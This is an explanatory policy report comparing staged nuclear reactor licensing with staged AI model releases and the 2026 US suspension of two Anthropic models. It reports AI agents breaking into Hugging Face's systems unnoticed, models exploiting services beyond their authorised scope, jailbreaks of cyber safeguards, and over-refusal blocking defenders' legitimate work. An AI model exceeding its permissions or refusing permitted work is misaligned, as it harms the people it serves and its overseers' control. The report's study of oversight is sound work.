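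According to Dircks (1982), in *Final Amendment to 10 CFR Part 50 and to Appendix E*, NRC staff sent the commissioners this exception in September 1981. It became a rule the next year. Its wording later caused a dispute over the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. According to an NRC staff paper, an appeal board considered whether a system for warning the public had to be ready before low-power testing. This drew attention to a discrepancy between the rule and the explanation published with it. The commission rewrote the rule in 1988.

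Congress used the same limit in a law that briefly allowed temporary licences before hearings had finished. A plant's first temporary licence could not allow more than 5% of full power, and the company had to petition again to go higher, according to LegalFix's *Temporary operating license*.

### From fuel loading to full power

The NRC guide sets out the start-up of a reactor in roughly this order:

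1. Before any fuel goes in, the company tests the pumps, valves, alarms and other systems. Companies have typically allowed at least nine months for this.
2. Workers load the fuel while instruments continuously monitor neutrons, the particles that sustain the chain reaction. A senior operator with no other duties supervises them. The company decides beforehand what to do if the readings differ from its predictions.
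3. Operators bring the reactor to first criticality, the point at which the chain reaction sustains itself. They approach it slowly enough that power would take at least about a minute to rise tenfold.
4. They run low-power physics tests, normally below 5% power. These measure, for example, how strongly the control rods slow the reaction, and help establish whether the reactor would still shut down with its most effective rod stuck out.
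5. They raise the power in stages. In pressurised water reactors, the most common type, the guide recommends hold points at about 25%, 50% and 75%. At a hold point, the increase stops until designated staff have evaluated and approved the test results.
6. At full power, they check how the plant copes with sudden events such as the loss of its entire electrical load.

The company writes acceptance criteria for each test in advance, with help from the plant's designers, and gives the NRC the procedures about 60 days before using them. This makes it harder to decide afterward that a bad result is good enough.

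For the later tests, the guide tells companies to predict how the plant will actually behave instead of using the pessimistic values in accident studies. Suppose engineers expect a valve to close in three seconds, but the accident study assumes it could take ten. If the valve takes eight, the plant would pass a test based on the study, but comparing the result with the engineers' prediction would show that they have misunderstood something about the plant.

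The guide also recommends ordering the tests so that safety never depends entirely on untested equipment. But some equipment can't be fully tested early. The valves that isolate the main steam lines, for instance, must be tested at high flow, which requires a fueled reactor. A reactor can therefore pass every low-power test and still fail one near full power.

Hold points also give the regulator less control than it might seem. The people who approve the results work for the company or on its behalf, and the guide isn't binding. NRC inspectors can watch the tests and review the results, but the company doesn't normally need a new licence to go from 25% to 50% power.

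### How the combined licence changed the gate at Vogtle 3

Vogtle 3, in Georgia, was the first American reactor to start up under a combined licence, which covers construction and operation. The NRC issued the licence in February 2012, so the main licensing decision came before most of the construction rather than at the end.

The licence included a long list of inspections, tests and analyses, each with an acceptance criterion. On 3 August 2022, the NRC found that the operator, Southern Nuclear, had met the criteria, and allowed it to load fuel. The reactor reached first criticality on 6 March 2023, supplied its first electricity to the grid on 1 April and reached full power on 29 May. It entered commercial service on 31 July.

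Vogtle 3 needed no separate low-power licence. Before fuel loading, the NRC had to decide only whether the plant met criteria settled a decade earlier, and opponents could request a hearing only on that question. For newer reactor designs, similar rules in the Code of Federal Regulations require the NRC to decide such challenges, as far as possible, within 180 days of announcing the chance to request a hearing or by the planned fuel loading date, whichever is later.

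Vogtle 3 still went through gradual start-up tests. Under an NRC inspection procedure for its design, the AP1000, inspectors select at least four start-up tests and review their procedures. If an emergency exercise reveals deficiencies in offsite planning, the holder of a combined licence may still be able to run the reactor at up to 5% power.

A company about to spend billions of dollars has good reason to prefer this arrangement, because it knows in advance what it must prove. But the NRC has to choose the criteria years before anyone can run the plant. If it leaves out something important, the plant can meet every criterion and still have a problem, and the NRC must then use its general powers to order changes or suspend the licence.

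### Diablo Canyon: errors that low power couldn't reveal

On 22 September 1981, the NRC licensed Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) to load fuel and run tests at up to 5% power at Unit 1 of its Diablo Canyon plant in California. Later that month, PG&E found and reported an error in the earthquake design of some equipment and piping. It postponed fuel loading and reanalysed parts of the design, which uncovered more errors. NRC staff then found that the company hadn't properly controlled the design information it exchanged with its earthquake consultants.

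The commissioners suspended the licence with immediate effect on 19 November, 58 days after it was issued. In the NRC's *Order Suspending License* (1981), they wrote that they would not have granted it if they had known about the problems. It was the first licence the NRC had suspended, according to The Economist's *Nuclear reactor's licence suspended after faults found*.

To get the licence back, PG&E had to pay for an independent check of the earthquake design work. The NRC would approve the companies doing the check and their plan after giving California's governor and the plant's opponents 15 days to comment on each. The checkers had to repeat a sample of the calculations and decide in advance when problems would require a larger sample.

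Commissioner Thomas Roberts agreed with the checks but objected to suspending the licence without a prior hearing. PG&E hadn't loaded fuel and had promised in writing not to do so until NRC staff agreed, so he thought the risk to the public was minimal. He was probably right about the immediate risk, but the suspension gave PG&E's promise legal force and put the burden on the company to show that the plant was ready.

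Low-power testing would probably never have found these errors. Running a reactor at 5% power can show whether its pumps and control rods work, but not whether its pipes would survive an earthquake.

The low-power licence still made the mistake easier to correct. Diablo Canyon wasn't supplying electricity, so the suspension didn't cut off any customers, and PG&E could inspect and modify a plant that was not yet radioactive. The NRC suspended the licence about two months after the first error was found, whereas Makena stayed on sale for more than three years after its trial failed.

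The suspension hurt PG&E, whose plant had cost $2.3 billion and stood idle for more than two years. An appeal board accepted the design checks in March 1984, with a condition on one of the cooling systems, and the commission then reinstated the low-power licence, as the NRC explained in a letter. The commission completed its decision on full power later that year in its *Memorandum and Order* (1984). The episode also harmed the NRC's reputation. In a letter to Congressman Leon Panetta, the NRC called the timing of the discovery "indeed unfortunate" and said it understood why Congress and the public had lost some confidence in licensing.

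### Seabrook: a limit that operators ignored

Seabrook received its low-power licence on 26 May 1989. On 22 June, with the reactor at about 3% power, operators switched off the main coolant pumps to check that water would keep circulating naturally and carry the heat away. The NRC had required this kind of test since the Three Mile Island accident.

Under the test procedure, operators had to shut down the reactor if the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the cooling system's pressure, fell to 17%. The New Hampshire Office of the Attorney General's *Memorandum of Investigation Concerning Seabrook Low Power Testing Transient Event* (1989) reconstructs what happened next.

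A few minutes into the test, a steam valve stuck open. The cooling water lost heat and shrank, and at 12:29 the level in the pressurizer fell to 17%. The supervisor in charge of the reactor told the test director that the level had reached "your limit", but he kept the reactor running while his crew dealt with the problem. They found and closed the valve at 12:31, after the level had dropped to 14.5%. Over the next three minutes, NRC inspectors told three members of the company's staff that the procedure required a shutdown. The supervisor ordered one at 12:36, but mainly because the pressure was now rising towards a different limit.

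The delay didn't endanger the public. The plant's normal procedures called for a shutdown only when the level fell below 5%, and the test limit was higher because the test stopped producing useful data below 17%. The operators therefore treated the limit as guidance. The test staff knew it was mandatory but deferred to the supervisor, and the senior managers in the room didn't know the limit well enough to intervene. There were 57 people in the control room, and investigators heard that some staff felt they were "on show".

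The company had fixed a clear limit in advance, but the people with the power to stop the test also needed to know the limit and believe that it applied to them. Understanding the reason for it probably would have helped too. A company memo explaining the 17% figure, reproduced with Hodges (1989) in *Activities for the Week of 6/27/89*, is dated 29 June, a week after the test.

The test revealed something important about the company, at a power level where the company's mistake caused no damage. The attorney general's office called the staff's actions the only indication the public had of how they might respond to unexpected failures. The NRC would have learned much less about this from a test that went smoothly.

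The company and the NRC then misunderstood each other in two phone calls about restarting the reactor. Managers thought they were doing what the NRC wanted, while NRC officials thought the managers were playing down the incident and rushing to restart. The attorney general's office blamed both sides and argued that a regulator must immediately tell a company what it has to do before it can resume.

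On 23 June, an NRC letter recorded the company's commitment not to restart without the agreement of the agency's regional administrator. The company drew up 55 corrective actions, and the NRC reviewed all of them before agreeing to a restart on 9 January 1990, according to documents sent by Bachmann (1990), a lawyer for the NRC staff. The delay of more than six months was probably a more serious penalty than the $50,000 fine in the NRC's *Notification of Significant Enforcement Action* (1989). The delay's cost is hard to estimate, though, because the NRC didn't license Seabrook for full power until March 1990 anyway.

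Opponents of the plant tried to use the test as evidence in the licensing case. A licensing board refused to reopen the case, and the opponents' appeal was still pending when the NRC allowed the restart, as Bachmann told the appeal board. The results of the low-power stage affected when testing could resume, but they didn't automatically become part of the formal decision on the next stage. A regulator that wants to learn from a small release needs a rule requiring it to consider the results before allowing a larger one.

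Seabrook's later tests went better. As the plant increased its power in 1990, NRC inspectors found that the test results either met preset criteria or had been properly evaluated. The reactor shut down unexpectedly twice during one inspection period, and the inspectors witnessed and evaluated both events.

### Shoreham: a test that left a radioactive plant

Seabrook and Diablo Canyon went on to supply electricity. Shoreham, on Long Island in New York, never entered commercial service. In 1983, Suffolk County officials concluded that they couldn't safely evacuate the area around the plant and refused to take part in emergency planning. Governor Mario Cuomo supported them.

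The 5% rule allowed the NRC to license low-power testing without settling this dispute, and it did so in July 1985. State and county officials objected to making the plant radioactive when it might never get permission to run at full power, but a federal appeals court refused to stop the testing.

The NRC then changed its emergency planning rules in 1987, which made it harder for local governments to block a plant by refusing to take part in emergency planning. A company can rely on its own offsite plan if it has made a sustained, good-faith effort to get governments to participate. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, the NRC may presume that officials would generally follow the company's plan in a real emergency.

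By the time this could help Shoreham, its owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, was ready to give up, and in February 1989 it agreed to close the plant in a settlement with the state. The NRC granted a full-power licence that April, but the company never used it. A public authority bought Shoreham, which had cost more than $5 billion, for one dollar and dismantled it.

Shoreham's low-power running produced in total only about as much energy as two days at full power, but it contaminated the reactor and made the fuel radioactive. The authority had to decontaminate and dismantle parts of the plant and pay another utility to take the slightly used fuel. Decommissioning cost roughly $180 million, most of which would have been unnecessary if nobody had started the reactor.

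The tests at 5% power could show whether the reactor worked, but they could not have settled the main dispute, which was whether people could evacuate after an accident. The company would mostly have gained time, because it could have moved to full power sooner if the NRC had approved its emergency plans.

Saving time can be worth the risk if approval is likely enough. Suppose each month of delay costs a company $40 million, and early testing saves three months. The company gains $120 million if it is later allowed to run the reactor at full power and does so, but must spend $180 million on decommissioning if it doesn't. On these figures, early testing is worthwhile only if the chance of full operation is above 60%. When Shoreham's testing began, the county and the governor had refused to help with a plan that the NRC's rules then required, so the company's chances were very uncertain.

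A company may also take this gamble when it shouldn't, because it can pass some of the losses on to others. Long Island's electricity customers paid for much of Shoreham through their bills. A regulator therefore has reason to ask who would pay if the project never got past the first stage, and whether the company should set aside the money before it starts.

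## How can the release of an AI model be staged?

AI companies already stage some releases voluntarily, giving a model to a small group first and to larger groups later. The company picks the early users and decides when to expand, so none of these programmes amounts to a conditional approval. Regulators can still learn from them which limits are practical and where firmer rules would be needed.

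### GPT-2, one size at a time

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text fairly convincingly. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so at first it published only a small version with 124 million parameters. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

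Between releases, OpenAI gave larger versions to a few research groups and looked for misuse. By November it reported no strong evidence of misuse, though people who use machine-written text to deceive rarely disclose it. Two graduate students had published their own copy of the full model in August, so withholding the original then did little to prevent misuse.

The smaller versions of GPT-2 released in the early stages were less capable, and so less dangerous in anyone's hands, much like a reactor at low power. But OpenAI published the weights each time and could not have taken any of them back. In the programmes of 2026, the company can withdraw access, but the first users get the full model.

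### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected partners. It was a general-purpose model, but Anthropic thought it was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026). Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing, and its launch partners included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

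About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, joined in June. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it chose partners whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

In June, Anthropic said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards against misuse, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them. A week later, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Fable 5 blocked some risky requests and passed them to an older model. An Anthropic manager told Axios that this would also divert some legitimate security work (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). Anthropic may have decided that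 crude safeguards were good enough while it worked on more precise ones. The June announcement had set no measurable test for safeguards, so outsiders couldn't check whether Fable 5's were robust enough.

Anthropic has since widened access in two ways. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes one of them, which lets some business customers use Mythos 5 inside a product that scans their own code and suggests patches. These customers get the model's help with one task without unrestricted access to the model.

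Security teams and life scientists can also apply for direct access through separate verification programmes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the version they could get by mid-November, which has the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2 but fewer safeguards. By default, Anthropic keeps these users' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI began vetting cybersecurity users in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Its programme, now called Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on some general models for defensive work such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds specialised models that can develop exploits, code that takes advantage of a security flaw.

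The Blue and Red tiers differ greatly in what they let users do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models carried out advanced requests, such as getting past a login system. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers through Red, completed 95.0%.

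Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be adults with an eligible paid plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Red is for businesses, which go through stronger verification. OpenAI forbids both groups to test systems without authorisation or to pass their access on to customers. It also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which leaves it a lot of discretion.

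OpenAI released the next Red model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, but only to Red customers it had approved separately. OpenAI said it was "expanding access over time", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), but that statement includes no conditions for the expansion.

### The Astra rollout

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely but held back its strongest cyber functions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first to get that rating. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

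A small group of testers got these functions first. It included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*. Some Daybreak organisations got Astra for ordinary work on 3 September, and most paying customers and developers were due to get it within days. The rollout excluded users on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

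OpenAI planned to extend the cyber functions to Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". In late November, eleven weeks after the launch, Blue customers still did not have them. OpenAI may have had good reasons, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it tested Astra or, if it did, whether Astra passed.

### What plays the part of reactor power?

A nuclear reactor that has only run at 5% power contains far less radioactive material than one that has run at full power, regardless of who operates it. An AI model, however, is just as capable with 50 users as with 50 million, so a regulator has to limit something else.

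The number of users is easy to count, but capping it does little when one skilled attacker could cause most of the harm.

Limits on a model's tools mainly protect against attacks by the model itself. If it can't reach the internet or run code, it can't attack anyone on its own initiative, but a malicious user can still copy the code it writes and run it elsewhere.

A developer can similarly stage the length of autonomous tasks. A model that has to stop every hour for a person to check its work can do damage unobserved for at most an hour. Users could get around this limit by starting a new task with notes from the last one, so the developer would have to watch for linked tasks.

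For misuse, stronger safeguards are the closest equivalent to running a reactor at low power, because they reduce what each user can get from the model. But the model still has the capability, and a jailbreak can give a user the blocked functions in minutes, whereas a reactor at low power has no hidden stock of fission products to release.

A cap on computing capacity would limit the total work that all users can get from a model, however many accounts they open. But it can't prevent an individual attack, because one attack may need very little computing. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, cost $1.2 million and covered 948 potential issues. That is about $1,300 per issue, which is less than many legitimate customers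 spend.

The developer therefore has to combine several limits in a rollout, and should loosen them one group at a time. If it admits users it doesn't know and allows longer tasks in the same week, it will struggle to tell which change caused any problem that follows.

### A four-step example

The plan below is for a hosted model with strong cyber skills, and its numbers are invented. Each step ends at a hold point, as in reactor start-up tests. An "all-purpose jailbreak" means one that gets the model to comply with every kind of request the safeguards should block.

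| Step | What the regulator allows | What the developer measures | Condition for passing the hold point | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 vetted organisations, with tasks of up to one hour in a sealed test environment | Attempts by the model to exceed its instructions | No attempts in 30,000 tasks | The model reaches any outside system |
| 2 | The same organisations, with tasks of up to eight hours on their own live systems | Attempts to exceed instructions, and any damage | No attempts in 30,000 of these longer tasks | The model damages a live system or reaches someone else's |
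| 3 | 100,000 members of the public, with one-hour tasks in a sealed environment and full cyber safeguards | Jailbreaks that paid outside attackers find, and the time taken to fix them | Four weeks without an all-purpose jailbreak, and a fix for every other serious one within 24 hours | An all-purpose jailbreak works for more than 24 hours |
| 4 | Any number of public users, with the same tools and safeguards as in step 3 | Attacks traced to the model, and the time taken to fix jailbreaks | A full review after 180 days, or access returns to step 3 | An all-purpose jailbreak works for more than 12 hours |

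Step 2 allows more tools and longer tasks. Step 3 opens the model to strangers, so it removes those extra tools. Step 4 expands access only by adding users, and the deadline for fixing a jailbreak gets shorter because more people could be using it. Letting the public run longer tasks would require a further decision.

If the developer misses a condition, the model stays at its current step. If a stop rule applies, access returns to the previous step the same day, or ends if the model is at step 1, and the investigation comes afterwards. At Seabrook, the operators tried to fix the problem before obeying the limit. An AI developer should therefore name someone who can reduce access without asking the sales team, and the regulator should review the results at each hold point instead of leaving that to the company.

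The pace of new models is a serious problem for any plan like this. If each of the first three steps takes a month, a model reaches step 4 after three months. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers Astra's successor, on 17 November. On this schedule, the successor would have been ready before Astra reached step 4.

Repeating every step in full for each new version would mean the public was always using old models, but reusing the previous version's results would mean relying on evidence about a model that nobody uses any more. A sensible compromise is to repeat the first two steps quickly, since 50 organisations need to run only 600 tasks each, and to shorten the third only if the safeguards haven't changed.

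### What a million clean sessions prove

The figure of 30,000 tasks comes from a short calculation. If a model does something harmful in a share *p* of its tasks, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. After *n* tasks without harm, a regulator can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, which is one in 10,000 for 30,000 tasks.

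A million clean sessions lower the limit to three harmful events per million sessions. At that rate, a service that handles ten million sessions a day could have up to 30 harmful events a day, or 3,000 in the 100 days it would take to reach a billion sessions.

A large expansion can be risky even if the last step had no harmful events. By the same formula, a next step with ten times as many sessions could still have up to 30 harmful events, whether the last step had a thousand sessions or a million. The regulator should decide how many events it could tolerate and limit the expansion accordingly.

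A rule that allows no events also fails many good models. A model that misbehaves once in 100,000 tasks is ten times safer than step 1 requires, but it has a 26% chance of misbehaving at least once in 30,000 tasks. The regulator could instead require about 47,500 tasks and allow one event. That gives the same 95% limit and raises this model's chance of passing from 74% to 92%.

Allowing retakes makes it more likely that a model will pass by chance. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without misbehaving. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one such clean run rises to about 40%. The regulator therefore has to count every attempt and require the developer to fix the cause of a failure before trying again.

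Step 1 would be hard to pass but probably not impossible. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber avoided exploiting services outside its authorised scope 99.93% of the time, according to ETV Bharat, a failure rate of about seven in 10,000. It never failed when given the standing instructions it gets in actual use, but how much that proves depends on the number of tests.

### Why real use is worse than the formula

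The calculation assumes that somebody notices every harmful event. If monitoring catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI didn't find out for a week, according to Forlini, so its records for that week would not have included the break-in.

Sessions aren't independent either, because misuse is deliberate and a few people commit most of it. A million clean sessions might come from only 2,000 users. The sample size for estimating the share of malicious users is then 2,000, and the limit is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. At that limit, ten million public users could include up to 15,000 malicious ones.

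Even this is too optimistic, because the developer picked early users it trusts rather than a random sample. Their clean record is decent evidence of how the model behaves when honest people give it work, but almost no evidence of what strangers will try. The example plan therefore relies on the vetted organisations to test the model's own behaviour and on paid attackers to test the safeguards.

Attackers can also try again. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within eight attempts. The real odds could be much lower, because OpenAI also uses classifiers and treats suspicious accounts more strictly. They could also be higher, because a person can learn from each refusal.

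Once one person finds a jailbreak, others can copy it. Suppose only one session in a million produces a working jailbreak, but the finder posts it online and 10,000 people use it the next day. If the service handles ten million sessions a day, the rate of harmful sessions rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. The developer could not have predicted this rise from earlier clean sessions, however many there were. How quickly a developer closes a jailbreak can matter more than how rarely people find one, so the plan measures both.

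### Who gets to go first?

The best argument for staging the release of a cyber model is that defenders can fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws in about two months. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and its developer, Mozilla, soon began fixing them.

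These figures are for flaws found, but the benefit depends on how many are fixed. Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and patching flaws is now the bottleneck. It also predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. A head start of that length is much more useful to an organisation that can patch its systems in weeks than to one that takes a year.

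Early users also find faults in the product. Security researchers complained that OpenAI's previous cyber model kept refusing legitimate work, and OpenAI raised the share of advanced requests its model completes from 57.3% to 95.0%. Customers will usually report a refusal that blocks their work but have little reason to complain that a model is too helpful, so a regulator that relied on their feedback would mostly hear arguments for looser safeguards.

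Selected access also gives AI companies power over everyone else's security. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos. It also pointed out that such access lets AI companies make money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly. The launch partners included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose competitors had to wait. Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's biggest investors, were also launch partners.

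Amazon and Google run software that billions of people depend on, so almost any sensible list of partners would include them, and their selection doesn't prove favouritism. A patch from Google also protects people who have never heard of Glasswing. But choosing partners by how many people an attack on them could affect will always leave out a rural hospital. A safer browser helps the hospital but doesn't fix the mistakes in its own network.

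Defenders without full access may be worse off than attackers. Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against criminals who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. During the July attack, Hugging Face tried to defend itself with Anthropic's models, but the models refused, so it used an open Chinese model instead. This is a strong argument for vetting defenders before an emergency.

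Staging also reduces public scrutiny. When OpenAI won't name Astra's testers, outsiders can't judge whether they were independent or competent. Partners who want to keep their access may hesitate to publish criticism, and researchers without access can't check the company's claims.

A regulator could address some of this by publishing the selection criteria and the names of most participants, and by letting rejected applicants appeal. It could also reserve places for researchers who are free to publish without the developer's permission. These rules would slow the first stage a little, but they wouldn't require the developer to give unvetted people dangerous access.

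A lottery might pass over the operator of a national power grid, so the regulator would first have to give places to the few organisations whose failure would hurt the most people. It could then fill the remaining places by lottery among qualified applicants, which would be fairer than lobbying and produce better evidence. If 1,000 hospitals qualify and the developer can support 200, the regulator can compare how quickly the 200 winners and the 800 others fix known flaws. The FDA's restricted drug programmes had no such comparison group.

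## What happened when the US government suspended and reinstated AI models in 2026?

In June 2026, the US government began making AI release decisions that companies had previously made themselves. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after launch, let them return in stages, and asked OpenAI to limit the release of another model to about 20 customers. No licensing statute covered these decisions, so officials and companies worked out the conditions as they went along.

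### An order that disclaimed licensing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. In it, the White House gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber skills of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as covered frontier models. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

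1. ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners;
3. work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

The order sets no standard for models to meet and doesn't specify what happens if the government's tests go badly. The 30 days cover only the government's early access, so the order doesn't limit how long trusted partners could have a model before the public does. It also disclaims mandatory licensing. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer that cooperated fully would gain no right to release its model.

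Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing without a statute authorizing it, and the order invoked none. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department turned to export law.

### From launch to shutdown in three days

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to partners in Project Glasswing. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

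On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government then phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not describe.

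A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any "foreign person" access, wherever that person was. Letting a foreign national use a model inside the United States counted as a "deemed export". The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and explained how to apply for a licence but didn't say why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

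The restriction did not cover Americans using the models in the United States. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's call.

It was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm advised companies to look for software that automatically sent requests to the models, because an internal tool might pass along a foreign employee's request unnoticed.

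Glasswing partners also lost access to Mythos 5, although Amazon's report concerned the safeguards on Fable 5. Preventing misuse of Mythos 5 depended much more on Anthropic's choice of partners, and nobody had publicly accused those partners of misuse. The government may have objected to foreign organisations having the model at all, but it didn't explain this in its letter.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

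Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

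This is good evidence that the code Fable 5 produced was not especially dangerous, though all of it comes from Anthropic or from an expert Anthropic gave the report to. It doesn't fully answer the government's concern. Officials may have worried more about how easily Fable 5's safeguards failed than about what it produced, since the underlying model could do much more.

Anthropic responds that the safeguards deliberately block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's technique only got through some of that margin. Before launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and others had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and none had found a universal, or all-purpose, jailbreak.

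The government gave much less detail. An administration official told Axios that models at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration so it could make sure the government's national security systems were ready. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's attitude and said none of this would have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

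Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. He said it rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

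Anthropic says CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that other officials had found inadequate. These views can be reconciled. CAISI may have tested the original safeguards only after the suspension, and very strong safeguards may still be too weak for such a capable model. But without a published evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether the government had good grounds for the suspension.

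### The terms of reinstatement

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. Three days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the restrictions and who would decide. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether other available models had the same capability and whether Commerce had judged them by the same standard. They wanted answers by 26 June.

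On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to organisations listed in an annex to a new letter. The annex listed over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Fable 5 remained restricted. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

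The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the three commitments described in Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw. Anthropic published its own, longer list the same day.

| Subject | Commerce's letter, as reported | Anthropic's post |
|---|---|---|
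| Safeguards | Anthropic will proactively detect and address security risks | A new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases |
| CAISI's testing | Not among the reported commitments | CAISI has tested the old and new safeguards |
| Access before release | Anthropic will cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models | Government partners will get early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards |
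| Information sharing | Anthropic will report malicious activity to the government | Anthropic will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response |
| Research | Not among the reported commitments | Anthropic will set up dedicated teams and provide computing power for government testing and research |
| Industry rules | Not among the reported commitments | Anthropic will work towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation |

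Only the three commitments in Commerce's letter come with a stated sanction. Lutnick wrote that the department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. "Circumstances changed" is so broad a ground that Commerce would rarely need to prove a breach. This gives the department plenty of power over Anthropic but makes the commitments less important. The commitments are also vague, and it would be hard to show, for example, that a company had failed to be "proactive" about security risks.

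There is no stated penalty if Anthropic breaks its additional promises. The promise of early access applies only to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in certain areas, and the post doesn't specify who decides which models qualify. Anthropic still has good reason to keep these promises, because breaking them might provoke the department that can restrict its models again.

The arrangement that lasted from 26 to 30 June was much easier to enforce. If Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to a foreign organisation that wasn't on the list, it would have broken a specific rule backed by criminal penalties. After the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners should regain access to the model.

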